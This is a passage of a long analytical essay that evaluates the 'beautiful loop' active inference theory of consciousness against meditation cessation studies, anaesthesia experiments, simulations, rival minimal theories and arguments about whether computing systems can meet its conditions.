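Laukkonen says all three conditions can be falsified. Rivalry and masking experiments already test parts of the second, and blindsight is relevant to the first. He expects the loop to be the hardest to test because it resembles what researchers already know, which is that information travels widely within the brain and consciousness is lost when that sharing breaks down.

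As evidence, he cites meditators who report briefly losing consciousness. He says that communication between their brain regions drops and that researchers find the same with propofol, general anaesthesia and ketamine, although these cases differ more than his list suggests.

### Gaps in a meditator's consciousness

Some advanced meditators in the Theravada Buddhist tradition report "cessations", in which all experience stops, usually for a few seconds, then returns with unusual clarity. The most detailed recordings come from one man, Daniel Ingram, a meditation teacher with 26 years of practice and a co-author of the research. In *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis*, van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from 19 places on his scalp over 29 sessions. Ingram couldn't signal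 during a cessation, so the researchers located each one by the involuntary blink that came with it. He graded the cessations after each session, and they analysed 37 he had given the top grade.

The researchers used the phase lag index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently one signal leads or trails another. It excludes signals that rise and fall at exactly the same moment, because a single source in the brain can reach two electrodes at once. They averaged the index over all pairs of electrodes.

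In the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second), the fitted line started at 0.233 about 21 seconds before the cessation and fell. After the cessation it started at 0.204 and rose for the rest of the 40 seconds analysed. The researchers don't give the unit of time for the slopes. If it is one of their two-second segments, which fits the other results, the index fell by roughly a tenth, to about 0.21, before the cessation and recovered to about 0.26 afterwards. "Breakdown" is a strong word for a drop of that size. No such dip appeared around 27 randomly placed control markers.

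The blink swamped the signal, so the researchers left out about three seconds on either side of it and have no measurement of connectivity during the cessation itself. *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events* (van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one session Ingram also pressed a button after each cessation, typically 3.6 seconds after the blink began and never more than 7.2 seconds after. If the other cessations were as short, he was conscious again for most of the 18-second period in which average connectivity was lowest. Connectivity may have fallen much further during the excluded seconds, but most of the low values were recorded while he was awake and, by his own account, unusually clear-headed.

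A separate measure of integration across the whole network didn't change, which fits poorly with an argument about widespread sharing. Alpha waves also weakened in the same recordings, which may explain some of the drop in the index because weak waves are harder to time. Weaker alpha doesn't necessarily mean lost awareness. *Content-Free Awareness* describes an expert meditator who reported clear awareness with no particular content, and whose alpha power also fell sharply. An earlier study of six cessations in two other people found stronger long-range synchrony at higher frequencies, though muscle activity may have contaminated that result.

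### Longer cessations

A few meditators say they can enter a cessation on purpose and stay in it for minutes or hours. *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) gives preliminary results from one such person, whose alpha synchrony was weaker during cessation than when awake or napping. The paper compares this with earlier findings on propofol and ketamine. That comparison is probably the source of the list in the interview.

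Later studies make the comparison with anaesthesia less convincing. Shinozuka and Sacchet (2025), in *Neural complexity and extended cessations*, recorded electrical and magnetic signals from three meditators. Anaesthesia consistently makes such signals less complex, but they found no significant difference in complexity between extended cessation and two ordinary mental tasks. With only three people, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

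Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three meditators during three 15-minute sessions each, and compared these with sessions in which they counted backwards or recalled the past week. Activity became more synchronized within parts of the visual cortex and less synchronized within the insula, the hippocampus and parts of the prefrontal cortex, but the brain as a whole didn't quieten. Connections weakened in areas that combine many kinds of information and strengthened in sensory and motor areas. Some of the changes went in the opposite direction in one participant, who used a different method to enter extended cessation.

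If the meditators really had no experience, their scans are more useful to the beautiful loop theory than scans of a brain that has largely shut down, because they suggest that awareness can stop when only certain links fail. But the study's main measure compares each point in the brain with its immediate neighbours, so it can't show whether precision estimates were still circulating. Yang and colleagues consider the results broadly compatible with active inference and workspace theory. The claim that the meditators had no experience also rests on what they said afterwards, and someone who had experiences but formed no memory of them would say the same.

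### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

Anaesthetic drugs allow a more direct test of communication. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues gave 18 healthy volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine, six per drug, until they no longer responded. The researchers then stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded how the activity spread.

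They summarized each response with the perturbational complexity index. A computer marks each part of the cortex as active or inactive at each moment after the pulse, then measures how far it can compress the resulting grid. The grid compresses well if only one spot responds, because it is nearly all blanks, or if the whole cortex responds in the same way. The index is high only when activity reaches many areas and they respond differently.

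| | Propofol | Xenon | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean index when awake | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mean index under the drug | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Range under the drug | 0.20–0.30 | 0.08–0.24 | 0.35–0.55 |
| Response to the pulse | Stayed local | Spread widely as one simple wave | Spread widely in a complex pattern |
| People who reported dreams | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Propofol fits Laukkonen's argument well, since the activity faded without leaving the place the researchers had stimulated. Xenon fits it less well, because activity spread across the cortex but nobody reported an experience (one person had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking), so widespread transmission isn't enough for experience. The theory can accommodate this, because a hyper-model learns from differences between layers, and a wave that looks the same everywhere would provide almost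 no information about which layers are reliable.

Ketamine doesn't belong on Laukkonen's list. All six volunteers given the drug were unresponsive, but when they woke they described long, vivid dreams that had a storyline and no connection to the room they were in. Their index was close to its waking level. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* reports the same contrast with a different measure of complexity, which fell sharply under propofol and stayed higher under ketamine.

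This also undercuts the comparison with cessation. If ketamine weakens alpha synchrony, according to the 2023 cessation paper, and people dream under ketamine, weaker alpha synchrony can't be a reliable sign that awareness has gone. The two findings come from different experiments, possibly at different depths of anaesthesia, so it would be worth measuring alpha synchrony and dreaming in the same people.

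Chance is a poor explanation for the dream reports. If six of the 18 volunteers would have reported dreams on any drug, the probability of all six being in the ketamine group would be 1 in 18,564. A more serious worry is that propofol and xenon might have erased memories of dreams instead of preventing the dreams. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all 12 people given those drugs forgot, but they acknowledge that people can forget dreams or invent them on waking.

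The ketamine results fit the theory well. Dreams already satisfy the first condition, and the complex response to the pulse suggests that distant brain areas were still influencing each other. The volunteers lost the ability to respond, which isn't one of the three conditions.

### One cut, three failures

Even the propofol result doesn't single out epistemic depth. If we cut every connection between the senses in the small program that combines the dog, flash-and-sound and fog examples, seeing a dog no longer makes a bark more probable, so the program loses its unified model. A flash no longer shifts a nearby sound, so the program can't bind the two. Errors in sight no longer lower the weight on touch, so the global precision loop is lost too.

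Propofol may similarly disrupt the loop, binding and the unified model together, so the loss of awareness could be due to any one of them or some combination. A rival hypothesis, that awareness needs only a unified model with well-bound contents, also predicts unconsciousness under propofol. If that result has a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

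Cessation has the same problem. Prest and Berryman (2026), in *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, propose that a meditator who keeps releasing mental tension lowers the precision of beliefs at one level of the hierarchy after another, starting at the top. On their account, experience stops when even the lowest-level beliefs are too imprecise to support it. This explains cessation by the loss of the contents of experience, without needing a hyper-model that has stopped tracking them.

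Laukkonen says the theory gets many of its tests "for free" from global workspace theory and integrated information theory (which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form an integrated whole). These tests are useful, but they measure long-range communication, which is important in all three theories. The anaesthesia results could have counted against the loop theory, for instance if people had reported rich experiences under propofol while their brain activity stayed local. That didn't happen, so the results are consistent with the loop theory and also with its main rivals.

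### A simulated agent with a dial

A simulation avoids this problem in principle, because a programmer can change one quantity without changing the wiring. Hayato Idei, Keisuke Suzuki and Yuichi Yamashita do this in *Awareness of being*, published in September 2026. Their agent, the food-seeking one described earlier, runs on a recurrent neural network, in which earlier states feed into later ones. Separate modules handle the agent's energy level, its position and a cue that shows where the food is, and higher modules combine this information.

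The researchers trained ten copies of the network, then studied them at rest. They held the energy signal perfectly steady and let the network generate its own predictions about position and cues, unchecked by the outside world. They then varied a single number, the "meta-prior" W, in the free energy:

F = −accuracy + W × complexity

When W = 1, this is ordinary free energy, with the complexity of every module included. The same W applies to the agent's beliefs about the recent past and the near future, where expected uncertainty about the senses replaces the accuracy term.

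In the thermometer example, the best estimate becomes (3 × 26 + W × 20) / (3 + W), where 26 is the reading and 20 the prior. At W = 1 this gives 24.5 degrees, as before. At W = 0.1 the estimate is 25.8, close to the reading, and at W = 10 it is 21.4, much closer to the prior. A higher W therefore makes the agent rely more on what it already believes.

The researchers tried seven values of W from 0.1 to 10, with 1 as the baseline, and counted how often the agent imagined staying still or moving. With W above the baseline, the agent spent significantly less time imagining itself still and covered more distance in its imagination. At W = 10, the free energy of its predicted future sometimes surged even though the agent's energy level hadn't changed. The surge altered its high-level beliefs about the state of its body and led it to imagine more movement. Idei and his colleagues compare this with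 mind-wandering.

Low values of W tended to have the opposite effect, which the paper compares with mindfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Stillness did not increase significantly from the baseline (p = 0.16), nor did imagined distance decrease significantly (p = 0.31). Free energy was significantly lower at low W and higher at high W, but some of this may result from how it is calculated, because the same complexity is weighted a hundred times more at W = 10 than at W = 0.1.

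W changes the balance between beliefs and evidence in every module at once, as a hyper-model must. But the agent doesn't infer W. The researchers chose each value and kept it fixed throughout a trial, so the agent's errors couldn't change it. W is therefore a preset weight, like the security camera's 8 p.m. rule, but on a much larger scale. The agent does learn how noisy its senses are, which is closer to real precision tracking, but the experiment didn't vary that ability.

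To turn W into part of a hyper-model, the researchers would have to make it a hidden state, give the agent a prior over its values and let prediction errors update it. That is close to the further level they speculatively connect with epistemic depth. The present results show that one global weight can shift an agent between states resembling calm and distraction. People are aware in both states, so the results concern what occupies a mind more than whether it is aware.

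### An experiment that could separate the conditions

Meditators could provide a partial test now. Yang and colleagues want to scan the same people during extended cessation and during other advanced meditative states. The most useful comparison would be between extended cessation and content-free awareness. Both have almost no content, but only the second involves awareness, so a difference in long-range communication would be hard to attribute to the loss of rich content. Such a difference still wouldn't show that the communication carried estimates of precision.

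A sharper experiment would disturb only the tracking and keep contents and binding constant. Because the hyper-model is supposed to set the weights on which contents and binding depend, the experiment would freeze those weights instead of removing them. In a steady environment, the thermometer system reaches the same estimate whether it keeps checking its precisions or stopped checking them an hour ago. Two systems could therefore have the same beliefs about the world while only one was still tracking its own reliability, and according to the theory, only that one could be aware.

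Researchers could first try this in a simulation. They would let an agent infer W, record the values, and replay them in a second run with identical input. The agent's beliefs about its surroundings would be the same in both runs, but in the replay W would no longer respond to errors. A burst of sensory noise would then reveal the difference, because only the agent still inferring W would adjust. The test would show how an agent behaves when its tracking is frozen, but not whether either agent is aware.

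In people, the experiment needs a measure of global tracking that doesn't depend on reports of experience. Following the fog example, researchers could make sights and sounds unreliable and check whether people also begin to trust touch less. They would then look for an intervention that prevents this drop in trust but doesn't change how much people rely on touch when nothing is noisy. Laukkonen suggests magnetic or electrical stimulation for modulating the loop, and a drug that acts on neuromodulation is another candidate. The main difficulty would be finding an intervention this selective, and there may not be one.

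With the intervention in place and the noise turned off, the researchers would check that everything else still worked. Seeing a dog should still make people expect a bark, and a flash should still shift their perception of a nearby sound by the usual amount. The perturbational complexity index should stay near its waking level. If any of these changed, the experiment would have the same confound as the propofol studies.

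People would rate how clearly they saw and heard things during the task and describe the whole period afterwards. A drop in confidence alone shouldn't count as support for the theory, because someone who can no longer judge the reliability of their senses might become hesitant about an experience that hasn't changed. The theory would gain strong support if someone did the task normally but later described the period as a blank, as people do after propofol.

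If experiments repeatedly found that people went on having ordinary, vivid experiences after the carry-over between senses disappeared, with contents and binding intact, then global precision tracking wouldn't be necessary for awareness. The third condition would then be false on its fairest reading. Laukkonen and his co-authors could always say that some tracking had survived undetected, so they would need to agree before the experiment on what counts as losing it.

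## Which condition explains awareness: removing them one at a time

Freezing the loop in a working brain would test whether awareness needs epistemic depth. It wouldn't show whether every system that meets all three conditions is aware, or what the reality model and Bayesian binding contribute. The theory's claim has been stated in several ways, so we need to clarify it before looking at those questions.

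### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

A single aware system that lacked one of the conditions would refute the claim that each is necessary, and a single unaware system with all three would refute the claim that they are jointly sufficient. No single case could refute the weakest claim, that each condition makes awareness more likely.

Laukkonen says that he and his co-authors looked for the conditions necessary "for consciousness to be explained". Strictly, these are requirements for an explanation of consciousness, and may not be requirements for consciousness itself. An explanation of human colour vision has to mention three kinds of cone cell, but dogs see colours with two. Similarly, the loop could be essential to explaining human awareness even if some other creature were aware without it.

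Ma and Kanai read the theory more strongly, as proposing "jointly necessary" conditions. On this reading, a system that lacks any one of the conditions cannot be aware. Whether having all of them is enough for awareness remains open.

Chandaria and colleagues, who include two of the theory's three authors, make only the weakest claim when they assess particular systems. They say that finding an indicator of consciousness in a system should raise our confidence that it is conscious, to the extent that we trust the theories behind that indicator. Their seven computational indicators include a world model, attentional competition and meta-modelling, which covers hyper-models.

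They illustrate the method with a fly, which they suppose has a world model of sorts and some selection by attention, but probably no metacognition or meta-modelling. The fly still scores 0.913, mostly because it maintains and moves a living body. The score falls only to 0.841 when they put 80% of the weight on behaviour and computation. They made up the inputs, so the scores aren't estimates of whether flies are conscious. But someone who was sure that flies lack a hyper-model, and 50% confident that awareness requires one, couldn't give a fly more than a 0.5 probability of being aware.

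Researchers can consistently propose that the loop is necessary and accept that they may be wrong when they assess a fly. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that rival theories may each have found one part of a larger explanation, though their supporters tend to treat that part as essential. The most natural reading of the beautiful loop theory is that each condition is necessary and that it is undecided whether the three together are sufficient.

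### The eight combinations

Each of the three conditions can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The verdicts below follow from treating each condition as necessary for awareness. Most of the cases are thought experiments built from the earlier examples.

| Reality model | Binding | Loop | Case | The theory's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A light switch | Not aware |
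| Yes | No | No | The dog table, enlarged to cover a whole street, which lists probabilities but never settles on a scene | Not aware |
| No | Yes | No | The flash-and-sound calculation running by itself | Not aware; perhaps impossible, as the winner has no model to enter |
| No | No | Yes | The fog estimate for three sensors, with no model of what they detect | Not aware; perhaps impossible, as there is no model to share |
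| Yes | Yes | No | A brain that settles on a coherent scene while its precisions are frozen | Not aware |
| Yes | No | Yes | A robot that tracks its own reliability but keeps every interpretation of the scene in play | Not aware; impossible if the loop can carry only a settled scene |
| No | Yes | Yes | A factory where each camera settles on its own picture and one monitor rates all the cameras | Not aware; perhaps impossible, as there is no single model to bind into or share |
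| Yes | Yes | Yes | A person who is awake | Aware, if the three conditions are jointly sufficient |

An awake person meets all three conditions and is aware, but this doesn't show that the conditions are sufficient, because people also have bodies, needs and living neurons, any of which might matter. A better test would be a system that had the three conditions and as little else as possible, which is why the small-program objection is so awkward for the theory.

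Some of the combinations may be impossible. Laukkonen and colleagues define binding as a competition to enter the world model. The flash-and-sound calculation can run by itself, but then it chooses between two interpretations without binding the winner into anything larger. The loop also needs a model, because it shares beliefs, and a system can't have beliefs without a generative model of something.

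A global loop creates a little unity by itself. In the fog example, before any evidence arrives, the probability that hearing is off by more than 1.0 in either direction is 0.33. If sight is off by that much, the probability for hearing rises to 0.58, because fog is then more likely. The factory's monitor would connect its cameras in the same way, giving them a shared model of reliability but still no shared model of what is on the factory floor.

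The robot is a harder case because the answer depends on what the loop carries. Chandaria and colleagues draw the feedback as starting from the finished world model, after the competition. If that is essential, a system can't have the loop without binding. In the abstract, however, the system shares "Bayesian beliefs", which it has before it settles on anything. A probability of 0.61 for one source and 0.39 for two is already a belief, so the robot could share it.

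Suppose the stricter version is right and the loop requires both other conditions. Only four combinations are then possible: nothing, a model alone, a model with binding, and all three. Saying that the loop is sufficient for awareness would be equivalent to saying that the three conditions are jointly sufficient, because any system with the loop would also have the other two. The loop would explain awareness "alone" only because its definition included the other conditions. Researchers could remove the loop and keep the model and binding, but they could not remove either of those and keep the loop.

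So the most informative combination is a brain with a model and binding but no loop. It is possible on every reading, and the freezing experiment is meant to produce it.

### What each condition explains

The conditions also explain different things. The reality model explains what a person experiences, such as a street, a barking dog, or a body standing on the pavement. Binding explains why they have one experience and not another, for example why they hear a voice coming from the puppet instead of the ventriloquist. The loop is supposed to explain why there is any awareness at all.

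Laukkonen gives the conditions roughly these roles, but his wording makes the division unclear. He equates the reality model with conscious experience, and he also says that contents go from "unconscious to conscious" by winning the competition. If both statements were literally true, the loop would only have to explain the sense of knowing about an experience that already existed.

A more consistent version is that binding determines which contents an aware person experiences but doesn't explain why the person is aware. This fits binocular rivalry, in which the image a person sees keeps changing while the person stays aware.

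The main argument that the loop alone explains awareness is by elimination. Blindsight suggests that information can guide behaviour without awareness, artificial agents have world models but few people think they are aware, and the brain appears to bind some signals unconsciously. If models and binding can both occur without awareness, something else must turn it on, and the loop is the only condition left. Chandaria and colleagues describe the loop as what might switch on "the light of awareness".

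But elimination only works with a complete list of candidates, and this list has just three. Deane, for example, would add an organism's needs. Elimination can also mislead if the conditions work together. When someone strikes a match and sets fire to wood, we say that the match explains the fire, but it would have done nothing without oxygen. The loop could likewise make the difference in a brain that already has a unified model and bound contents, without being able to produce awareness by itself.

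The reality model probably helps explain awareness too. Chandaria and colleagues mention the standard objection to recurrent processing theory that feedback occurs throughout the brain, including in circuits that researchers don't associate with consciousness. Proponents of the beautiful loop theory can reply that only a global loop counts. But "global" means that the loop covers the whole reality model, so part of the explanation for why there is awareness comes from the condition that was supposed to supply only content.

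Another, more damaging possibility is that the loop supplies content as well. Whyte and colleagues treat meta-awareness as one more thing a person can be conscious of, based on an inference about the state of the brain. The feeling of "I know that I know" could be similar. If so, someone whose loop stopped would still see the street and hear the dog, but would lose a background sense of knowing that they did.

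These possibilities predict different results for the freezing experiment. If the loop turns awareness on, people should later describe the period as a blank. If it supplies a feeling of knowing, they should describe a street that looked normal but felt strange, perhaps less certain or less present. Researchers would need to ask carefully, because "it felt like nothing" could mean either.

Nobody has done the experiment, and the simulations don't settle the matter. *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness* (2022), a review of active inference models, found them promising but preliminary, and listed the felt side of experience among the things the framework still had to explain. The loop was one attempt to explain it. So far, the evidence at most supports the loop as a reasonable candidate for what makes a system aware when it already meets the other two conditions.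 The claim that the loop alone explains awareness is much harder to defend.

### Awareness with almost no content

Reports of pure awareness offer a quick test of whether binding is necessary, because a meditator who is aware of almost nothing seems to have almost nothing to bind.

The test affects the two parts of binding differently. Competition could continue, because "everything is quiet" can still beat "there's a noise outside". Coherence is harder to find, because a single remaining content has nothing to fit together with, so the requirement is either trivial or unmet. Laukkonen and his co-authors could say that the quiet inference still has to cohere with the meditator's background knowledge, such as where they are sitting. But if that knowledge is no longer part of the experience, it isn't clear why awareness should depend on coherence with it.

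Meditators' reports can't establish that awareness ever becomes completely empty. A meditator can describe the state afterwards only by remembering something about it, even if just that it was clear or peaceful, and that may have been a content at the time. The safest conclusion is that awareness doesn't require much binding at any given moment. This fits the division of roles above, in which binding determines the contents of experience and so does little when there are hardly any. It fits less well with the claim that binding is as necessary for awareness as the loop.

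### The minimal theory in active inference

Whyte and colleagues built a smaller theory from the same mathematics by looking for features shared by existing active inference models of consciousness, including models of rivalry, emotion and mind-wandering. They borrowed a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos between the hard core of a research programme, which its supporters hold fixed, and a protective belt of assumptions, which they can revise when a prediction fails.

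The hard core's first claim is that all behaviour, conscious or not, serves to minimize variational and expected free energy. Its second is that the contents of consciousness can't change unless the system's posterior beliefs change too, although those beliefs can change without any change in experience.

The last part distinguishes conscious beliefs from unconscious ones. Low in the hierarchy, the brain tracks quantities that vary continuously, such as brightness. To report what they see, people must choose between discrete alternatives, such as "face" and "house". Whyte and colleagues propose that beliefs become conscious at the point where the brain converts continuous quantities into discrete alternatives. Beliefs below that point change too quickly to guide such choices, and beliefs far above it change too slowly to match what people experience.

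A conscious belief has to be capable of guiding a choice, even if it never does. For example, someone can hear a clock ticking and do nothing about it. The belief also has to be precise enough to distinguish between the alternatives.

This theory could drop most of the beautiful loop's distinctive features. It needs a model with discrete alternatives, but not one that unifies the world, body and self. It keeps a kind of competition, because a precise belief in "face" leaves little probability for "house". However, the winner doesn't have to cohere with everything else the person believes, and there is no global loop. Whyte and colleagues leave these features out because they include only what the models need to reproduce the experiments.

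They also sketch how the smaller theory could explain the loss of awareness in sleep, where one might expect it to need a loop. They simulated a system that receives short sequences of tones, with a lower level that tracks each tone and an upper level that tracks the pattern across the sequence. When they made the upper level's expectations about change less precise, its late response to an unexpected pattern almost disappeared, but the lower level's early response to an unexpected tone remained. Researchers have found the same combination in sleeping people.

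That can't be the whole explanation, because the late response is missing both in dreaming sleep and in deeper sleep, when people report fewer dreams. Whyte and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of sleep differ in how precisely the two levels are connected. In deeper sleep, low levels of the chemical messenger acetylcholine would weaken the connection and take the upper level offline. In dreaming sleep, high acetylcholine restores the connection, but low noradrenaline leaves expectations about change imprecise. One scene can then turn into another that wouldn't usually follow it, as happens in dreams.

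In this explanation, precision changes without the system having to track it. Laukkonen and his co-authors could reply that such chemical messengers are what a hyper-model would use to control precision. That is plausible, but Whyte and colleagues reproduced the missing response in their simulation without a hyper-model, by lowering the precision by hand. They didn't simulate the difference between deeper sleep and dreaming, so that part of the account is still a proposal.

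The freezing experiment would distinguish between the two theories. If the weights were frozen in a steady environment, a person's beliefs about the street would still be slow and precise enough to guide a choice. The person should then remain aware under the minimal theory but lose awareness under the beautiful loop theory.

Whyte and colleagues' other main prediction is that a stimulus selected by a person's attention or next eye movement will enter consciousness sooner than an equally strong stimulus selected by neither. This is less useful here because Laukkonen and colleagues could easily predict the same. Attention raises precision, which helps an inference win.

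The minimal theory is simpler partly because it leaves out the hardest cases. Many robots have discrete beliefs that change slowly enough to guide their choices, and Whyte and colleagues avoid calling them aware by limiting their sufficient condition to humans and animals with similar brains. That limit is sensible, but it means awareness may also depend on some feature of those brains that the theory hasn't identified. The loop is one proposal for that feature. In human experiments, however, the minimal theory currently has the advantage because it explains many of the same results with fewer assumptions.

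### Precision and complexity as the minimum

Rorot looks for what the Bayesian theories of consciousness share, using the philosopher Wanja Wiese's idea of a "minimal unifying model". Such a model includes only necessary properties, can be made more specific later, and brings out what different theories have in common. Rorot lists two necessary properties, precision and complexity.

Precision mainly explains which information becomes available for report and action (access). Complexity is supposed to help explain why experience seems so special. To keep complexity low, the brain has to simplify its model of its own attention, as in attention schema theory. People who consult that model find something that appears to have no parts or mechanism, so they call it ineffable. Several theories in the review use some form of this idea.

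On this view, a theory could do without a single reality model, coherence between its contents, and a loop that shares beliefs throughout the system. But Rorot's summary of the field includes something close to a hyper-model. He writes that managing precision efficiently requires a higher-order model, which different theories describe as a self-model, an attention schema or a higher-order state. He leaves it off the minimal list, which might be wise, because one theory in the review has no single layer that controls precision. In Adam Safron's Integrated World Modeling Theory, many processes across the brain adjust precision as a by-product of other work.

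Both Rorot and Laukkonen's team therefore think that precision matters, but they differ over whether awareness requires one shared system for tracking it. Rorot proposes an experiment for another reason that is also relevant here. In continuous flash suppression, flashing input to one eye hides an image shown to the other. Rorot suggests this happens because the brain treats the strange flashing input as unreliable and lowers the precision it gives to both eyes, since they are usually about equally reliable. If someone has one weaker eye, the brain has probably learned to rate the eyes separately, so the flashing should hide the image less well.

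This is the fog example on a small scale, since errors in one channel make the system treat another as less reliable. A positive result would support shared precision tracking, at least within vision. It would also show that tracking determines which image a person sees, while the person stays aware throughout. Binding is meant to explain which image the person sees, so the result wouldn't support the loop as an explanation of awareness itself.

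Rorot states that precision and complexity aren't sufficient for consciousness. Precision can help resolve an ambiguity without determining whether someone is aware, and complexity only limits what other processes can do. He thinks both are clearly necessary within Bayesian theories, but he leaves open whether another kind of theory could explain consciousness in a system that never estimates the precision of its input.

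His proposal is limited as a rival to the beautiful loop because it can't explain why one system that manages precision is aware and another isn't, and he doesn't claim that it can. It is useful as a baseline, because if the minimal list explains an experiment equally well, that experiment doesn't support the extra conditions.

### Whether emotion is a further condition

Three conditions may be too many, as the smaller theories suggest, but they may also be too few. In July 2026, Kringelbach, Rosas and colleagues, including Laukkonen and Chandaria but not Friston, posted the latest version of their preprint *The Entangled Loop: Emotion, quantum-like interference and hierarchy in the architecture of consciousness*. If emotion were a further requirement, the original three conditions wouldn't be jointly sufficient, and the last verdict in the table would be wrong for any system that had all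 three but no emotions.

But emotion can be part of the architecture of consciousness without being necessary for awareness. Chandaria and colleagues cite Kringelbach and colleagues, along with several earlier works, for the view that feelings may be the oldest and most fundamental form of conscious experience. Even if that is true, later forms needn't have the same requirements as the oldest one, just as flying doesn't require six legs even though insects were the first animals to fly.

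Emotion could also be part of what the reality model represents, as the body is. In that case, the table would not change.

Emotion may instead be one way of running the loop. Chandaria and colleagues describe emotions in living things as compressed signals of how things are going, available throughout the system, that change how the whole organism behaves. Fear moves an animal from exploring to defending itself, and frustration signals that its current approach is failing. In the fog example, a single estimate summed up how well the senses were working and reset the weights in every layer. An emotion could do something similar for a whole organism, which would make it a biological form of epistemic depth, not an extra condition.

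The fog estimate concerns only reliability, while an emotion also concerns whether things are going well or badly. An animal can be quite certain that it is in danger, so high reliability doesn't mean that things are going well. If awareness requires judging how well things are going, a system could track its precision perfectly and still lack something essential, much as Deane argues.

Chandaria and colleagues allow for further requirements of this sort. They say that a predictive processing theory of consciousness needn't treat awareness as computation alone, and that an organism's constant regulation of its own body may be what keeps consciousness stable. Someone who accepted this could consider all three conditions necessary and still deny that a computer meeting them would be aware.

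## When a physical system really meets the conditions

We need to ask whether a computer could meet the three conditions before we ask whether meeting them would make it aware. The conditions concern beliefs and models, which can't be observed directly in a chip. A scientist measures voltages and decides to treat one of them as an estimate of temperature. The reality model, the competition and the loop might therefore be features of the scientist's description rather than of the chip.

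The thermometer example shows how much freedom the scientist has. Its estimate, s, changed at a rate of 3 × (26 − s) + 1 × (20 − s), which simplifies to 98 − 4s. This described a reading of 26 with a precision of 3 and a prior of 20 with a precision of 1. A reading of 38 with a precision of 1 and a prior of 20 with a precision of 3 gives the same rate. If a voltage in a circuit follows this equation, it settles at the same point under both descriptions, so observing it can't show whether the sensor or the prior has more weight. This is a serious problem for the theory because its third condition is about precision.

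### Inference "as if"

Friston has long written that brains behave "as if" they were making inferences. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that this holds only for an idealized brain. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston replies that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence. If a boundary separates a system from its surroundings, the activity inside can be read as inference about causes outside.

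Friston thinks inference can be an exact description of a physical system at a suitable scale. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and that description is exact at that scale, though someone who wants to land there needs a map of the craters. In the same way, he says, inference can exactly describe the activity of whole populations of neurons.

This is a good answer to the charge of idealization, but both descriptions of the thermometer circuit are exact too. Friston himself says the equivalence allows several interpretations. The equivalence also covers a very wide range of systems, so if "as if" inference were enough, far too many systems would have a reality model. The theory needs some reason to think that a system's beliefs are more than just one possible interpretation of its physics.

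### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that every such reading depends on someone who is already conscious. He works at Google DeepMind and thanks Chandaria for reviewing the paper. He starts from the standard account of how a physical system runs a computation and asks where its mapping, f, comes from. The mapping assigns an abstract state to each physical state, so that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. When the system physically changes from p to p′, the computation should go from A to A′.

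A transistor settles near certain voltages by itself, which he calls discretization. But nothing in the transistor makes a whole range of voltages count as the symbol "1". He calls assigning the range to a symbol alphabetization, and says it requires a "mapmaker", an agent that has experiences. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it doesn't change the computation, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol.

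Lerchner illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the same voltages can represent a melody, the melody played backwards, or a list of share prices. He concludes that no computation belongs to the device itself. He argues that physics gives rise to consciousness, and that conscious agents then form concepts and assign symbols to them. In his view, trying to derive consciousness from computation reverses this order and commits the abstraction fallacy, which is mistaking a description for the thing it describes.

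Lerchner cites the beautiful loop paper when he discusses the idea that "recursive epistemic loops" could amount to genuine understanding. He agrees that recursive systems can reproduce the structure of introspection, but denies that this gives them any meaning of their own. In the fog program, for example, the estimate of 0.73 changes the weight on touch because of voltages, and would do the same if the number stood for a share price. A hyper-model would only add more symbols for the mapmaker to interpret.

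In his view, sensors don't solve the problem either, because a converter turns a sensor's voltage into numbers on a scale that an engineer chose, and the program handles only those numbers. Similarly, connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into the atmosphere. He uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the belief that a body would make such a program conscious.

If Lerchner is right, no program becomes aware by running the loop. The three conditions could still be necessary for awareness in brains, because his argument is only about what computation can produce. Lerchner also allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution.

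Lerchner's argument is weakest in its treatment of organisms. He says that an organism's metabolism divides its surroundings into distinct states without any choice or inner reader. So some physical processes can make these divisions without an interpreter, and he needs an independent reason why only processes that already come with experience can do so.

### Relabelling and intervention

Ma and Kanai replied to arguments of this kind in June 2026. They agree that labels are up to the observer and that awareness can't depend on them. But scientists also choose which variables to measure, which ones to disturb and how finely to describe the system, and evidence can show that these choices are bad. Calling a voltage "fog" makes no prediction, but researchers can test a claim that two voltages depend on each other by changing one and seeing whether the other changes.

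Their first criterion is that a property must stay the same under any relabelling of the system's variables that doesn't change its dynamics. A triangle's angles stay the same when someone swaps the x and y axes, but nothing about a coin itself determines which side counts as "heads" in a bet.

The second criterion has two parts. The property must rest on variables that constrain one another, and this organization must be evident in how the system responds to interventions. A table that stores an answer for every possible question fails the first part. A metal strip that bends when heated responds reliably to interventions but also fails the first part, because it has only one variable when described simply. Ma and Kanai regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for any computational account of awareness. A simple memory network that settles into stored patterns meets both criteria,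 but they don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

Interventions can help distinguish between descriptions of the thermometer circuit. Suppose a researcher warms the sensor by one degree. The estimate should rise by 0.75 degrees if the reading has a precision of 3 out of a total of 4, but by only 0.25 degrees if its precision is 1 out of 4, so the result can rule out at least one of these descriptions. Lerchner's melody example is much less persuasive here because it concerns a single series of voltages, while a description of a working mechanism also has to cover how it would have responded to disturbances that never happened.

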